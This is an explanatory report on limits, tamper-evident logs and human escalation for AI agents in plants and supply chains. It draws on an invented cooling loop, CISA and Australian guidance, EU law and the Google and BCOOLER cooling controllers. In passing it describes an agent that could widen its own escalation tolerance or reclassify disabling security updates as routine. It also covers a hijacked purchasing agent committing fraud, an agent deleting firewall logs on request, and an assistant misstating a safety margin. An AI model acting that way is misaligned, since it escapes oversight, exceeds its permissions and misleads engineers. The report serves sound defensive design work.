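# Limits, logs and human escalation for AI agents in factories and supply chains

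## The three controls and the plants they are meant for

An industrial AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions in a plant, its engineering systems or its supply chain. Some agents only read data and draft reports. Others change engineering files, place orders or, in a few places, adjust a physical process.

Three controls can keep AI agents in check. Bounded tool access means limits, enforced outside the model, on which tools an agent may call, with what values, how often and under what conditions. A tamper-evident log shows whether any entry has later been changed, deleted or reordered. Escalation passes a decision from the agent to a named person when the sensor data or the model's own confidence falls below a set threshold. The process is held in a defined state until that person decides. The requirements for each control depend on which part of the plant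 the agent can reach.

### A plant from the bottom up

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a reactor gives off heat, and a loop of cooling water carries it to a tower on the roof, where fans blow air through the water. The lowest level of the control system consists of the devices that measure or act on the process: a thermometer in the water pipe, a flow meter, pumps, valves and the fans. These devices are wired to a controller, usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeats one fixed program many times a second. The controller compares the measured water temperature with a target value, the setpoint, and speeds up or slows down the fans to close the gap.

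Operators watch all this on control-room screens, which show readings and alarms and let them type in a new setpoint. The level above the control room has production software, which tracks which batch is in which vessel, and a database called a historian, which stores years of readings. The top level has the business systems for orders, stock and invoices. Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and run the physical process, to distinguish them from office IT.

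The Purdue model is the usual way to describe this arrangement, and it numbers the levels from 0 to 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other agencies in the US and six other countries, sorts equipment by these levels. The levels and equipment below come from CISA's guide. An agent's possible reach at each level is inferred from what the equipment does.

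| Level | What is there | What an agent could read | What an agent could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps | Temperature, flow, pressure | Settings inside a "smart" sensor or valve |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Setpoints, commands to valves, the running program | Setpoints, or the control program itself |
| 2: supervision of one line | Operator screens, supervisory control systems | Alarms, trends, what operators typed in | Setpoints sent from the screen, alarm limits |
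| 3: site-wide supervision | Production software, historians | Batch records, years of readings | Schedules, recipes, maintenance requests |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Order, stock and planning systems | Orders, prices, exported plant data | Purchase orders, production plans |

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant network. Most language-model agents would therefore be far from the physical equipment. Their mistakes can still reach it, because the levels describe where equipment sits and don't limit how far an error can spread. If an agent edits a control program on an engineer's computer, the next download copies the edit to the controller. If an agent orders the wrong grade of chemical, that chemical can end up in the reactor a few weeks later.

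### Three kinds of system

People use the word "agent" for software that has little in common, and the controls fit each kind differently.

A learned controller is a trained model that converts sensor readings into setpoints every few seconds or minutes, without using language. A few cooling plants and distillation columns already run under such controllers. The output is a short list of numbers, so engineers can easily cap each one. The danger is that a setpoint within its cap can still be wrong for the day's conditions, for instance after an equipment change that the training data did not cover.

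A language-model agent works through tool calls, which are requests to another program to read data or do something. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes an agent that helps engineers choose settings for a kind of 3D printing in which a laser melts metal powder. The engineer types a request in plain language, the model picks a tool and fills in laser power and speed, and a server runs formulas fitted to 279 simulations. The server also acts as a simple tool gateway, which is software outside the model that checks each call against fixed rules before it runs. It forces power into the range 160 to 430 W and speed into the range 100 to 1500 mm/s, and flags any value it changes. It rejects any material except one stainless steel. The ranges keep the formulas within the data they were fitted to, but they do not protect a machine, since AgentAM only recommends settings.

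With tools, the agent met every stated constraint in all 65 test runs where an optimisation request had a solution. The same model without tools invented tool calls or results in 80% of runs. But the limits did not keep the agent's written explanations accurate. In one answer it recommended settings with a predicted melt depth of 146 micrometres and described this as well within the range for reliable bonding between layers. That is only 9 micrometres above the depth at which the layers stop bonding, so an engineer who relied on the description would not have known how thin the margin was.

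Purchasing and planning agents are the remaining kind. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, groups them under management agents, which draw on business systems for demand forecasts, inventory and supply-chain decisions. These agents move money and goods, so their limits are things like a spending cap, a list of approved suppliers and a maximum quantity per order. They usually have hours to ask someone, while a learned controller may have seconds.

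### Why an error here is not like an error in a chatbot

A wrong setpoint from an agent takes effect at once, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it. The setpoint also stays in force after the agent's session ends, until someone changes it back, and changing it back may not undo physical damage such as a wrongly mixed batch or a cracked pipe. Ren and colleagues warn that, without reliable verification before execution, the errors of probabilistic models can damage equipment or disrupt production. They also describe current industrial use as early-stage, often tied to predefined workflows and still limited in process control.

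A physical process, such as a reactor heating up, continues while the model computes, the network is slow and the operator reads the message. Problems can therefore escalate before operators notice them, which is why CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control.

Stopping can be dangerous in a plant, so the assumption that it is safe is the habit that transfers worst from office software. The owner of a misbehaving chatbot can switch it off, but if someone switches off the cooling water to a reactor that makes its own heat, the temperature climbs. Even if they switch off only the agent, the controller needs a setpoint to hold, and somebody must have chosen it beforehand.

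### One cooling loop, three controls

Suppose the invented plant uses an agent to save electricity on the tower fans. The fans use less power when the cooling water is kept warmer, so the agent will tend to raise the water-temperature setpoint from its normal 24 °C. The plant's engineers set up the controls as follows.

The tool gateway lets the agent write only that setpoint, between 22 and 27 °C, in steps of at most half a degree and no more than once every 15 minutes. The agent can read the pumps, the alarm limits and the reactor temperature but cannot change them.

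Two checks can trigger escalation. The first, a sensor validity check, tests whether a reading can be trusted, not whether its value is dangerous. The water pipe has two thermometers, and if they differ by more than 1 °C, the agent must stop and call the shift supervisor. The second is a confidence threshold. Before each change, the model forecasts the reactor temperature and estimates the probability that it will stay in its normal band. If that probability is below 95%, the supervisor decides whether to make the change. Until the supervisor decides, the gateway moves the setpoint back to 24 °C, half a degree at a time, and the ordinary controller keeps running.

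The log takes an entry for every reading the agent used, every forecast, every request, the gateway's verdict and the supervisor's answer.

If scale builds up on the main thermometer until it reads 1.5 °C low, the controller slows the fans too much. The agent requests increases of half a degree at a time, and after six permitted steps over an hour and a quarter, the screen shows 27.0 °C while the water is at 28.5 °C. The gateway passes every request because the limit applies to a number in the computer, and that number is within it. The comparison with the second thermometer detects the fault as soon as the gap between the two readings exceeds one degree.

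Escalation and the log in turn depend on the limits. If the agent could edit the one-degree tolerance or the list of people to call, it could remove the condition that stops it, perhaps only because wider tolerances mean fewer interruptions and more electricity saved. The threshold works only because the gateway prevents the agent from changing it. The log is also worth little if the agent's own account can overwrite old entries.

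The threshold depends on the log, because a model that reports 95% confidence may be right 95 times in 100, or only 70. The match between stated confidence and actual results is called calibration, and the plant can only measure it from a record of past forecasts and their outcomes. After an accident, investigators can use the same record to establish what information the agent had and who approved what. The record does not show whether the thermometer was right, since even a tamper-evident log would preserve the false 27.0 °C reading unchanged.

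### Interlocks, safe states and the system the agent must not touch

Plants had protections against bad control decisions long before AI, and the three controls add to them. One such protection is the interlock, a fixed rule that blocks or forces an action whenever some condition holds. In the invented plant, an interlock prevents the pump that feeds the reactor from running unless cooling water is flowing, and neither an operator nor an agent can override it.

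The safe state is the condition a process goes to, or stays in, when control is lost or in doubt. It rarely means switching everything off. For this reactor, it means the feed valve is shut and the cooling valve is wide open. Designers often fit valves with springs that push them to the right position if power or air pressure fails. For a process that is safest running steadily, the safe state may be to change nothing.

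A safety instrumented system brings a process to its safe state using sensors, logic and actuators that are separate from the normal controls. Here it would have its own thermometer in the reactor, a small computer with a short fixed program, and a separate shut-off valve on the feed. At 95 °C it would close the feed and open the cooling water, even if the main controller signalled the opposite.

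The safety system is valuable because it is separate from the control system. If it shared the scaled-up thermometer from the example, a single fault would overheat the water and keep the safety system from detecting it. Giving an agent write access to the safety system would create the same kind of link, since one model error could push the process towards danger and also raise the temperature at which the protection acts. Engineers can also test a short fixed program against every condition it must respond to, which nobody can do for a language model. CISA says such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. An agent may receive readings from the safety system over a one-way link, but it should have no means of sending anything back.

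The agent needs other controls because the safety system responds to only a few extreme conditions. A spoiled batch, a slowly damaged pump or a warehouse full of the wrong solvent will never trip it. Each trip also stops production, and restarting a plant has its own risks. The gateway, the thresholds and the log cover the many errors that do harm without bringing the temperature near 95 °C.

### What companies say holds them back

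*Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing* (Edwards, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 33 interviews at 28 companies, calls reliability, verification and auditability central requirements for adopting agents. The constraints it ranks ahead of model capability are scattered data, security and regulatory rules, and old software that other programs cannot operate. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani restate these findings slightly differently, writing that interviews with more than 30 companies put reliability, verification and auditability ahead of model capability as requirements for adoption.

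An engineer at one large enterprise interviewed 22 in-house experts and found 26 different data sources. Some defence work has to stay on machines with no outside connection, which rules out models that run in the cloud. Many design programs are built for a person using a mouse and have no programming interface, so an agent cannot call them. Engineers are also used to tools that, unlike language models, give the same output for the same input, which lets them trace a failure to a line of code.

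Several interviewees demanded logs of the AI's outputs, replayable tool actions, attribution for each workflow and a record of exactly what each change altered. These demands come close to the log in the cooling example but fall short of it, because replay helps an engineer find a fault but does not prove that nobody has edited the record since. The interviewees were firmer on escalation, and Edwards and colleagues found that human verification was non-negotiable across safety-critical and regulated fields. Most of the companies were not running fully autonomous agents.

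It is uncertain how far this applies to a cooling loop. The sample included six large enterprises (NASA among them), 14 small or medium firms, five AI developers and three vendors of design software. The researchers recruited through their own networks and referrals, and they caution against treating the results as estimates of prevalence. Much of the material is about drawings, quotations, circuit boards and paperwork, with very little about running a continuous process.

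Practitioners in neighbouring fields report similar obstacles. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews about software engineering with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. Practices in production reached only levels 1 to 3 of a six-level scale, though four companies had experiments that went further, and the paper attributes the difference to a gap in verification. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) reports that companies writing software for embedded devices, the small computers inside machines and vehicles, said they lack established ways to certify agentic systems and face high demands for auditability.

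*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the models are ready and only the paperwork is missing. In its two-day industry trial, engineers who program industrial robots worked with and without an agent, and the agent made them neither faster nor better at producing working results. Experience with AI mattered more for using the agent well than experience with robots. The trial was short, and people may improve with practice, but it measured what engineers got done, which interviews cannot do.

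## What governments ask for: cyber-agency guidance and European machinery law

Most of what governments have published about industrial AI agents is non-binding advice. National cyber-security agencies have written two guides relevant to the three controls, one from December 2025 about AI in plants and one from May 2026 about AI agents in general. The European Union has binding rules in its AI Act and Machinery Regulation, but in July 2026 it changed how the two laws interact and gave companies more time to comply.

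### Guidance for AI in plants

CISA and its partner agencies wrote the December 2025 guide for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The oil company BP and several security suppliers contributed. Every recommendation is voluntary, according to a disclaimer at the end.

The agencies' central advice on tool access is to limit AI's active control of a plant unless there is a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision. Their reasons are safety and latency (the delay between a request and its result). If an AI system only makes recommendations, engineers can put these through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If it actively updates control logic, the agencies suggest points at which a person must step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the state of the process. In the cooling loop, the second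 thermometer is an alternative sensor, and a reactor going from normal running into shutdown would be a change of state.

The guide uses the word "limit", which is weaker than "prohibit", and does not specify how much unattended control is too much. A plant could let an agent move a setpoint by half a degree without human approval and still claim to follow the advice.

CISA also prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, so that the AI has no standing access to the plant network. For example, the historian could send a copy of its readings to a server outside the plant every few minutes, and the agent would read only that copy. An attacker who took over the agent would have no open connection back to the controllers. If the data has to reach the business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfers and audited intermediate stores.

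This works well for an agent that predicts when a pump will need maintenance, but not for the cooling agent, which needs inbound access to write a setpoint. The guide says any new connection path, such as remote access, should be approved and pass through the buffer network that already separates the plant from the outside. A tool gateway in that network, accepting only one kind of request, would fit this advice, but the agencies do not describe such a design.

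The agencies want logs to record the AI system's inputs and outputs with the time of each, so that investigators can trace its decisions. They also want the AI to appear in the log under its own identity, distinct from those of users and ordinary machines. If the cooling agent worked through the shift supervisor's account, the log would show that the supervisor had raised the setpoint to 27 °C. If it used the control server's account, the change would look like routine automation. In either case, an investigator could not tell how many of the day's changes came from the agent.

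The guide doesn't specify how long to keep the log or how to show that nobody has edited it. CISA concedes that a record of inputs and outputs may not explain a decision. There are tools meant to make a model's reasoning understandable, but the agencies call it an open question whether these tools are good enough for operational technology.

For escalation, the agencies ask owners to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for instance when the quality of the AI's outputs falls below what performance or safety requires. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and the plant's emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. This suits a continuous process because control passes to a system that could already run the plant. In the cooling loop, the ordinary controller would take over and hold 24 °C.

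Reverting to manual control requires people who can still do the job by hand. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose those skills, and recommends training them to check its output against other evidence, including vibration readings and their own senses. It also warns that false alarms distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns. Owners should therefore know how many false alarms to expect for each real fault. Suppose a fault affects one reading in 1,000, and a validity check catches every fault but also wrongly flags 1% of good readings. In 1,000 readings, the check will raise about 11 alarms, 10 of them false, and the supervisor would soon learn to ignore it.

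The guide's few figures all come from an invented example about predicting failures of an industrial generator. The AI must give 30 days' warning, cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and use no more than 80% of network bandwidth. The example requires only that false alarms be "rare".

### Guidance for AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, covers the agents themselves in more detail. It deals mainly with office IT and agents built on large language models, and refers readers to the December 2025 guide for governance in plants. A learned controller that uses no language is therefore outside its main subject, though much of its advice on permissions would still apply.

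The guidance generally advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to consider dropping a low-value process instead of automating it. Taken literally, the restriction to low-risk tasks would rule out most agents that can change anything in a chemical plant. But companies classify the risk themselves, by the likely impact of an action, its probability and whether they can reverse it. A company might well decide that a half-degree change in cooling-water temperature is low-risk.

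In one of the guide's scenarios, an organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions through it. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Because every action appears under the agent's trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and the fraud takes longer to find.

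The advice on privilege would block this attack at several points. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving an agent the minimum access its task requires and restricting it to an approved list of tools and versions. The system should check permission at every request, since a check made at start-up may go out of date. For high-impact actions, the agent should receive just-in-time credentials. It would have no permanent right to make payments, and a separate service would issue a key for each one that expires when the job is done. Agents must not be able to change their own privileges. The agencies also suggest splitting roles, so that one agent reads suppliers' emails and another releases money.

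These limits mostly govern who may use which tool and when. They deal less with the values an agent may send, which matter most in a plant. An agent with a valid credential for the temperature setpoint could still request 40 °C. The guide mentions "hard constraints" and safety policies at the interface between programs. A range of 22 to 27 °C would count as such a constraint, but the engineers have to work out the range themselves.

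The agencies say that decisions about when a person must approve an action should be "determined by system designers or operators, not delegated to the agentic AI system". The reason is the same as for not letting the cooling agent change its one-degree tolerance. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent told to maximise a computer system's running time might disable security updates to avoid restarts, and if it also set the approval rules, it could classify that as routine.

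The guide says people should approve high-impact actions before they happen. Its examples of actions where mistakes are serious are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. It suggests approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents plus a person for high-stakes ones. Agreement between agents may be a weaker check than it appears, because three agents built on the same model and using the same scaled-up thermometer readings would probably all approve the same bad setpoint. The agencies do not specify how different the approving agents should be.

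By default, agents should "stop and escalate issues to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios". This is difficult in a plant for two reasons. First, somebody or something has to recognise the uncertainty, and a model that cannot do so will not reliably stop. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that training usually rewards language models for answers people rate highly, and does not teach them to identify questions beyond their knowledge. Second, stopping may not be safe, as with the cooling water. The guide partly addresses this by recommending that agents keep some functions when others fail, but the December 2025 advice to fall back on ordinary automation is more useful to a plant engineer.

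The logging advice is the strongest part of the document. Agents should run in isolated areas with no write access to logs, so another component, such as the tool gateway, has to write the entries. Any request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it. Another scenario illustrates the risk: a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the insider was entitled to request the deletion.

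But protecting the log would not have exposed the purchasing fraud, because the entries accurately recorded what the agent's account did, and the attacker was using that account. For such cases, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, recording every change in privileges, and using independent monitoring systems to compare the agent's reports with the system's logs.

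The agencies also want companies to log prompts, tool calls, memory use and internal reasoning, among other things. They acknowledge that such logs become huge and repetitive, which makes them hard to search. They advise storing logs efficiently without losing critical information, but companies must decide which information is critical. After an accident involving the cooling agent, the sensor readings, the request and the gateway's decision would be more useful than pages of the model's reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached the number.

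### No numbers yet

Neither guide specifies the confidence level below which an agent must hand over to a person, how far two sensors may disagree, how quickly a person must respond, or how long to keep logs. Universal figures would be wrong in almost all settings. A one-degree tolerance may suit cooling water but be far too loose for a vaccine freezer, and CISA notes that each infrastructure sector has its own safe states and procedures.

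The agencies could still have set a method by asking each company to record its threshold, the data behind it, the expected false-alarm rate and the date of the next review. The guides include parts of such a method, such as regular reviews, performance indicators and risk assessments, but do not combine them into a procedure for setting a threshold. One plant could therefore escalate below 60% confidence and another below 99%, both could claim to follow the guidance, and an auditor would have no standard to check either figure against.

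According to CISA, current international AI standards are broadly aligned with office IT, and AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that plants require.

On 7 April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced work on a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure in a short concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026). A profile applies NIST's general framework for managing AI risk to a particular field. This one is meant to help operators choose risk-management practices and spell out their requirements to developers and suppliers.

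Several of the note's examples resemble the controls in the cooling loop. One is a plant-monitoring system that checks for conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified it. Another is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully when conditions turn bad and alerts human supervisors. Sheh and Stanley also promise "measurable steps" and attention to old equipment, which the cyber agencies mention mainly as an obstacle. So far, however, the note is only a call for contributions. It sets no tool limits, log requirements or thresholds and gives no completion date. NIST is also revising version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, the general framework on which the note builds.

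### How European law now treats AI in machinery

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its heaviest duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Four of its articles correspond to the controls. Article 12 covers automatic event recording, and Article 14 covers human oversight. Article 19 covers the logs that providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must keep. Article 26 covers the duties of deployers, the companies that use the systems.

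An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as acting as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The second applies to products covered by other EU safety laws, including machinery. An AI system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body that it meets the legal requirements).

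The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable and the treatment of machinery. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III, 16 months later than first planned, and from 2 August 2028 for products. The legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that will supervise the rules.

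Besides setting a new date, the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, which lists the product laws the Act works with. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, but for products in Section B they have to come through the product's own law. Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 therefore no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Little of the Act still does, beyond the classification rule, an article on real-world testing and some closing provisions.

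Instead, the European Union requires the European Commission to write new AI requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the essential health and safety requirements for machines. (The AI Act has an Annex III too, which is a different list.) The Commission will do this through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that fills in or updates the details of a law. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and must reflect these parts of the AI Act:

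- Articles 8 to 15, which include logging and human oversight
- Article 17, on quality management
- Article 19, on the provider's logs
- Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring a product after sale and reporting serious incidents

For escalation, the most important omission from the list is Article 26, which sets out the AI Act's duties for a factory that runs a machine with high-risk AI. The manufacturer will have to design the machine so that a person can oversee it, and can fit a screen that displays requests for a decision, but only the factory can make sure that someone competent is on shift to answer them. Workplace-safety law may still oblige the factory to supervise its equipment properly.

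How demanding the new requirements are will depend on how the Commission drafts them. They must "reflect" the relevant parts of the AI Act and give a consistent level of protection, which leaves the Commission room to adapt the wording to machines. For example, it could specify which events a robot's controller must log, which the AI Act cannot do for every product at once. Until there are standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that manufacturers who do so meet the corresponding machinery requirements.

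Supporters of the move can argue that one set of machine-safety rules is easier to follow than two overlapping ones. The legislators' stated aims were simplification and protection consistent with the AI Act. The drawback is that, for now, a company designing an AI safety component knows which articles the requirements must reflect but cannot read the requirements themselves.

Depending on the country, it may be able to test the component in a real factory before then. The European Union now lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products, provided they first adopt a framework of rules and notify the Commission. Such tests could provide evidence, missing from both cyber guides, about how often a threshold triggers and whether the person on shift responds in time.

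Industrial equipment often runs for decades, so systems that reach the market early may be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties for a long time. Where those duties apply directly, as with a safety component in a heating network, they cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. According to the preamble, the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit before December 2027 can keep selling identical ones afterwards. Suppliers therefore have a reason to sell a first unit before then. The preamble gives no example of a significant change, so it is unclear whether retraining a learned controller on new plant data would count.

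### Which agents the European rules reach

The Omnibus redefined "safety component" to mean a component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure or malfunction endangers them. According to the preamble, systems that serve only to optimise performance, automate work, assist users or improve convenience do not have a safety function.

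The cooling agent shows how hard this is to apply. Saving electricity is performance optimisation, so the agent has no safety function, but it is less clear whether its failure would endanger people. The supplier could argue that a wrong setpoint endangers nobody, because the gateway limits the setpoint and the safety system would still act. A regulator could reply that a fault which leaves the safety system as the last protection has already put people in danger. Both readings fit the definition. The supplier, who determines the intended purpose, also has a financial interest in the answer.

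An agent that is a safety component falls under the machinery route only if it is, or is part of, a product that the Machinery Regulation covers, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. A program that adjusts setpoints across a whole site may not be part of any particular machine. If the same agent ran a district heating network and counted as a safety component there, the AI Act would apply directly through its Annex III, including the duties on deployers in Article 26. The legal position of a learned controller can therefore depend more on what the plant supplies than on how the controller works.

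Language-model agents that only advise engineers are probably outside the high-risk rules. AgentAM, the 3D-printing assistant, is one example, since it is meant to help users and support process quality. An agent that edits a control program on an engineer's computer is also not normally a component of the machine, although the program may be. The machine's manufacturer still has to meet the health and safety requirements, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

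The answer would change if a manufacturer built a model into a protective function, for example to detect a hand near a press and stop the stroke. The model's declared purpose would then be to prevent injury, and the model would be high-risk if the press needed a third-party assessment.

An ordinary purchasing agent falls outside both laws' high-risk rules because it is not part of a machine, and buying solvents or spare parts is not one of the purposes listed in the AI Act. Those rules therefore do not require the company using it to cap the agent's spending, keep its logs or have a person approve large orders. The company still has a general duty under Article 4 of the Act to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the European Union has softened that article so that companies need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The voluntary guidance is most specific about this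 kind of agent, since the Australian Signals Directorate built a scenario around one.

Some industries, such as medicine production, have additional rules. The table compares the general rules, and its last column shows whether each one gives a figure for when a person must take over.

| Rule | Is it binding? | Tool limits | Log | Escalation | Threshold specified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, AI in plants, December 2025 | No | Limit active control without a human in the loop; push data out of the plant | Inputs, outputs and times; a distinct AI identity | Revert to non-AI systems when outputs fall below performance or safety thresholds | No; the owner sets it |
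| Australian Signals Directorate, AI agents, May 2026 | No | Minimum privileges, approved tools, just-in-time credentials | No write access for agents; a person reviews requests to delete logs | Human approval of high-impact actions; stop and escalate when uncertain | No; designers or operators decide when approval is needed |
| NIST profile, announced by Sheh and Stanley | No; in preparation | None yet | None yet | None yet | None yet |
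| AI Act, where its high-risk duties apply directly | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III purposes and 2 August 2028 for products | No list of permitted tools or values | Automatic logging (Article 12); provider's logs (Article 19) | Human oversight (Article 14); deployer's duties (Article 26) | No |
| Machinery Regulation, AI requirements to be added | Yes, by 2 August 2028 | For the Commission to set | Must reflect Articles 12 and 19 | Must reflect Article 14; Article 26 is not on the list | For the Commission to set |

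## Learned controllers in cooling plants and distillation columns

No rule yet sets when an AI system in a plant must hand over to a person, so companies that let AI control equipment have chosen their own limits. The longest public record of these choices comes from learned controllers. Google put one in charge of cooling at several data centres in 2018, and a Japanese chemical plant has used one to control a distillation column since 2022.

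### One control cycle at Google

In a data centre, pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry the servers' heat outdoors. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built a system that recommended settings for this equipment, and operators decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that this system saved around 40% of the cooling systems' energy, but the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort.

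Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the successor, which applies its settings directly. It repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
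3. The software discards combinations that break a list of safety constraints, which the data-centre operators wrote.
4. It also estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
5. It sends the action with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre.
6. The local control system checks that action against its own constraints.
7. If the action passes, the local system carries it out.

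If the plant still breaks a safety constraint under AI control, it switches automatically and gradually to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time, and the plant then runs on the on-site rules.

The operators' list and the local check both limit the controller, but only the local check fully counts as bounded tool access, because it runs outside the AI system. A bug in the cloud software might let an action past the operators' list, and the local system could still block it. Google also confined the controller to a narrower operating range for safety, and Gamble and Gao accept that this reduces the energy savings somewhat.

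Discarding low-confidence actions is a confidence threshold, but unlike the one in the invented cooling loop, it does not call anyone when confidence is low. The controller picks another action instead. The switch to a neutral state also depends on a threshold, set on the condition of the plant, and happens without waiting for a person. The controller makes 288 decisions a day, so a person could not sensibly approve each one. Gamble and Gao do not say what level of confidence counts as low, and their list of eight safety mechanisms does not include a tamper-evident log.

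As in the invented cooling loop, neither set of constraints can correct a false sensor reading. The design also needs a permanent connection that carries commands from the cloud into the plant. In its guide, CISA prefers to avoid this kind of connection.

### A related controller with its numbers published

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the details that Google's account leaves out, though for a different controller with a similar core algorithm. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding actions that lead to good results, in this case low energy use. DeepMind and Google tested the controller, BCOOLER, with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. The two test sites were a university campus and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

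At one site BCOOLER had 12 outputs, including a temperature for each of three chillers (40 to 52 °F, or about 4 to 11 °C), the flow of condenser water (700 to 5,400 gallons a minute) and the number of cooling towers in use (one to three). Every five minutes the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of outputs that satisfied 59 constraints. Because the constraints apply only to the values BCOOLER sends, the software can guarantee that it never breaks them.

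Another 24 constraints concern what the sensors will read afterwards, such as a maximum water temperature. Nobody can guarantee these, because the weather and the demand for cooling also affect the result. BCOOLER therefore used ten neural networks with different random starting points, each of which forecast the readings over the next 15 minutes. For a maximum limit *u*, an action survived only if

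μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten forecasts and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they disagree. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F. An action with an average forecast of 44.2 and a σ of 0.5 passes, since the sum is 44.7. An action with a lower average of 44.0 but a σ of 1.5 fails, since the sum is 45.5.

BCOOLER usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, again after a penalty for uncertainty. About 5% of the time, to collect new data, it instead favoured promising actions with uncertain effects. That comes to roughly 14 experiments a day on a working cooling plant, although each one still had to pass both sets of constraints.

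Agreement between the networks is weak evidence that their predictions are right, since they all learned from the same data. In early versions of the model, the proposed settings often had no effect on the predictions. The building's old program had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict energy use well from the other readings alone. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the problem. The team found it by testing the model on cases where engineers knew the answer, such as how energy use changes when one chiller runs instead of two.

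Control returned to the building's rule-based program if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no permissible action. DeepMind or Trane could also stop it manually if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to flip a switch to resume AI control. This manual restart comes closest to escalation, because the building ran in a defined state until a person decided to resume AI control.

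Defining the limits took a lot of work. Facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some constraints contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others barred it from actions that the old program took routinely, and the team worked with Trane to relax those constraints. A plant that installs a tool gateway should expect a similar period of correction, during which someone has to judge whether each relaxed limit is still safe.

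One improvement that Luo and colleagues report may have broken a temperature limit because of a sensor error. The thermometer inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, where the 45 °F limit applied. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, because the main thermometer then read 45 °F. If the main thermometer was correct, this saved energy safely. But if it was reading 2 °F low, the water was at 47 °F, and BCOOLER had learned to exceed the limit by the size of the error. Automatic checks detected many problems with the data, but the team found others only by watching closely or after the building had dropped out of AI control.

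### What the savings figures are worth

Each of the two trials lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based program ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers excluded the first two hours after each changeover. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's program at the university and 13% less at the commercial building, and kept to its constraints about as often. The team had tuned Trane's program beforehand, so it was harder to improve on than the program in an average building would be.

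The trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, and BCOOLER saved more when the weather was cool and demand was low. The savings could therefore be smaller at a site with long, hot summers.

Google is the only source for its figures. Gamble and Gao report that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical level at launch and around 30% below it nine months later. They attribute the larger savings to more training data. BCOOLER's savings also grew during its trial, but Luo and colleagues suggest more data, software fixes and autumn weather as possible reasons. A comparison with Google's own past performance cannot separate these effects.

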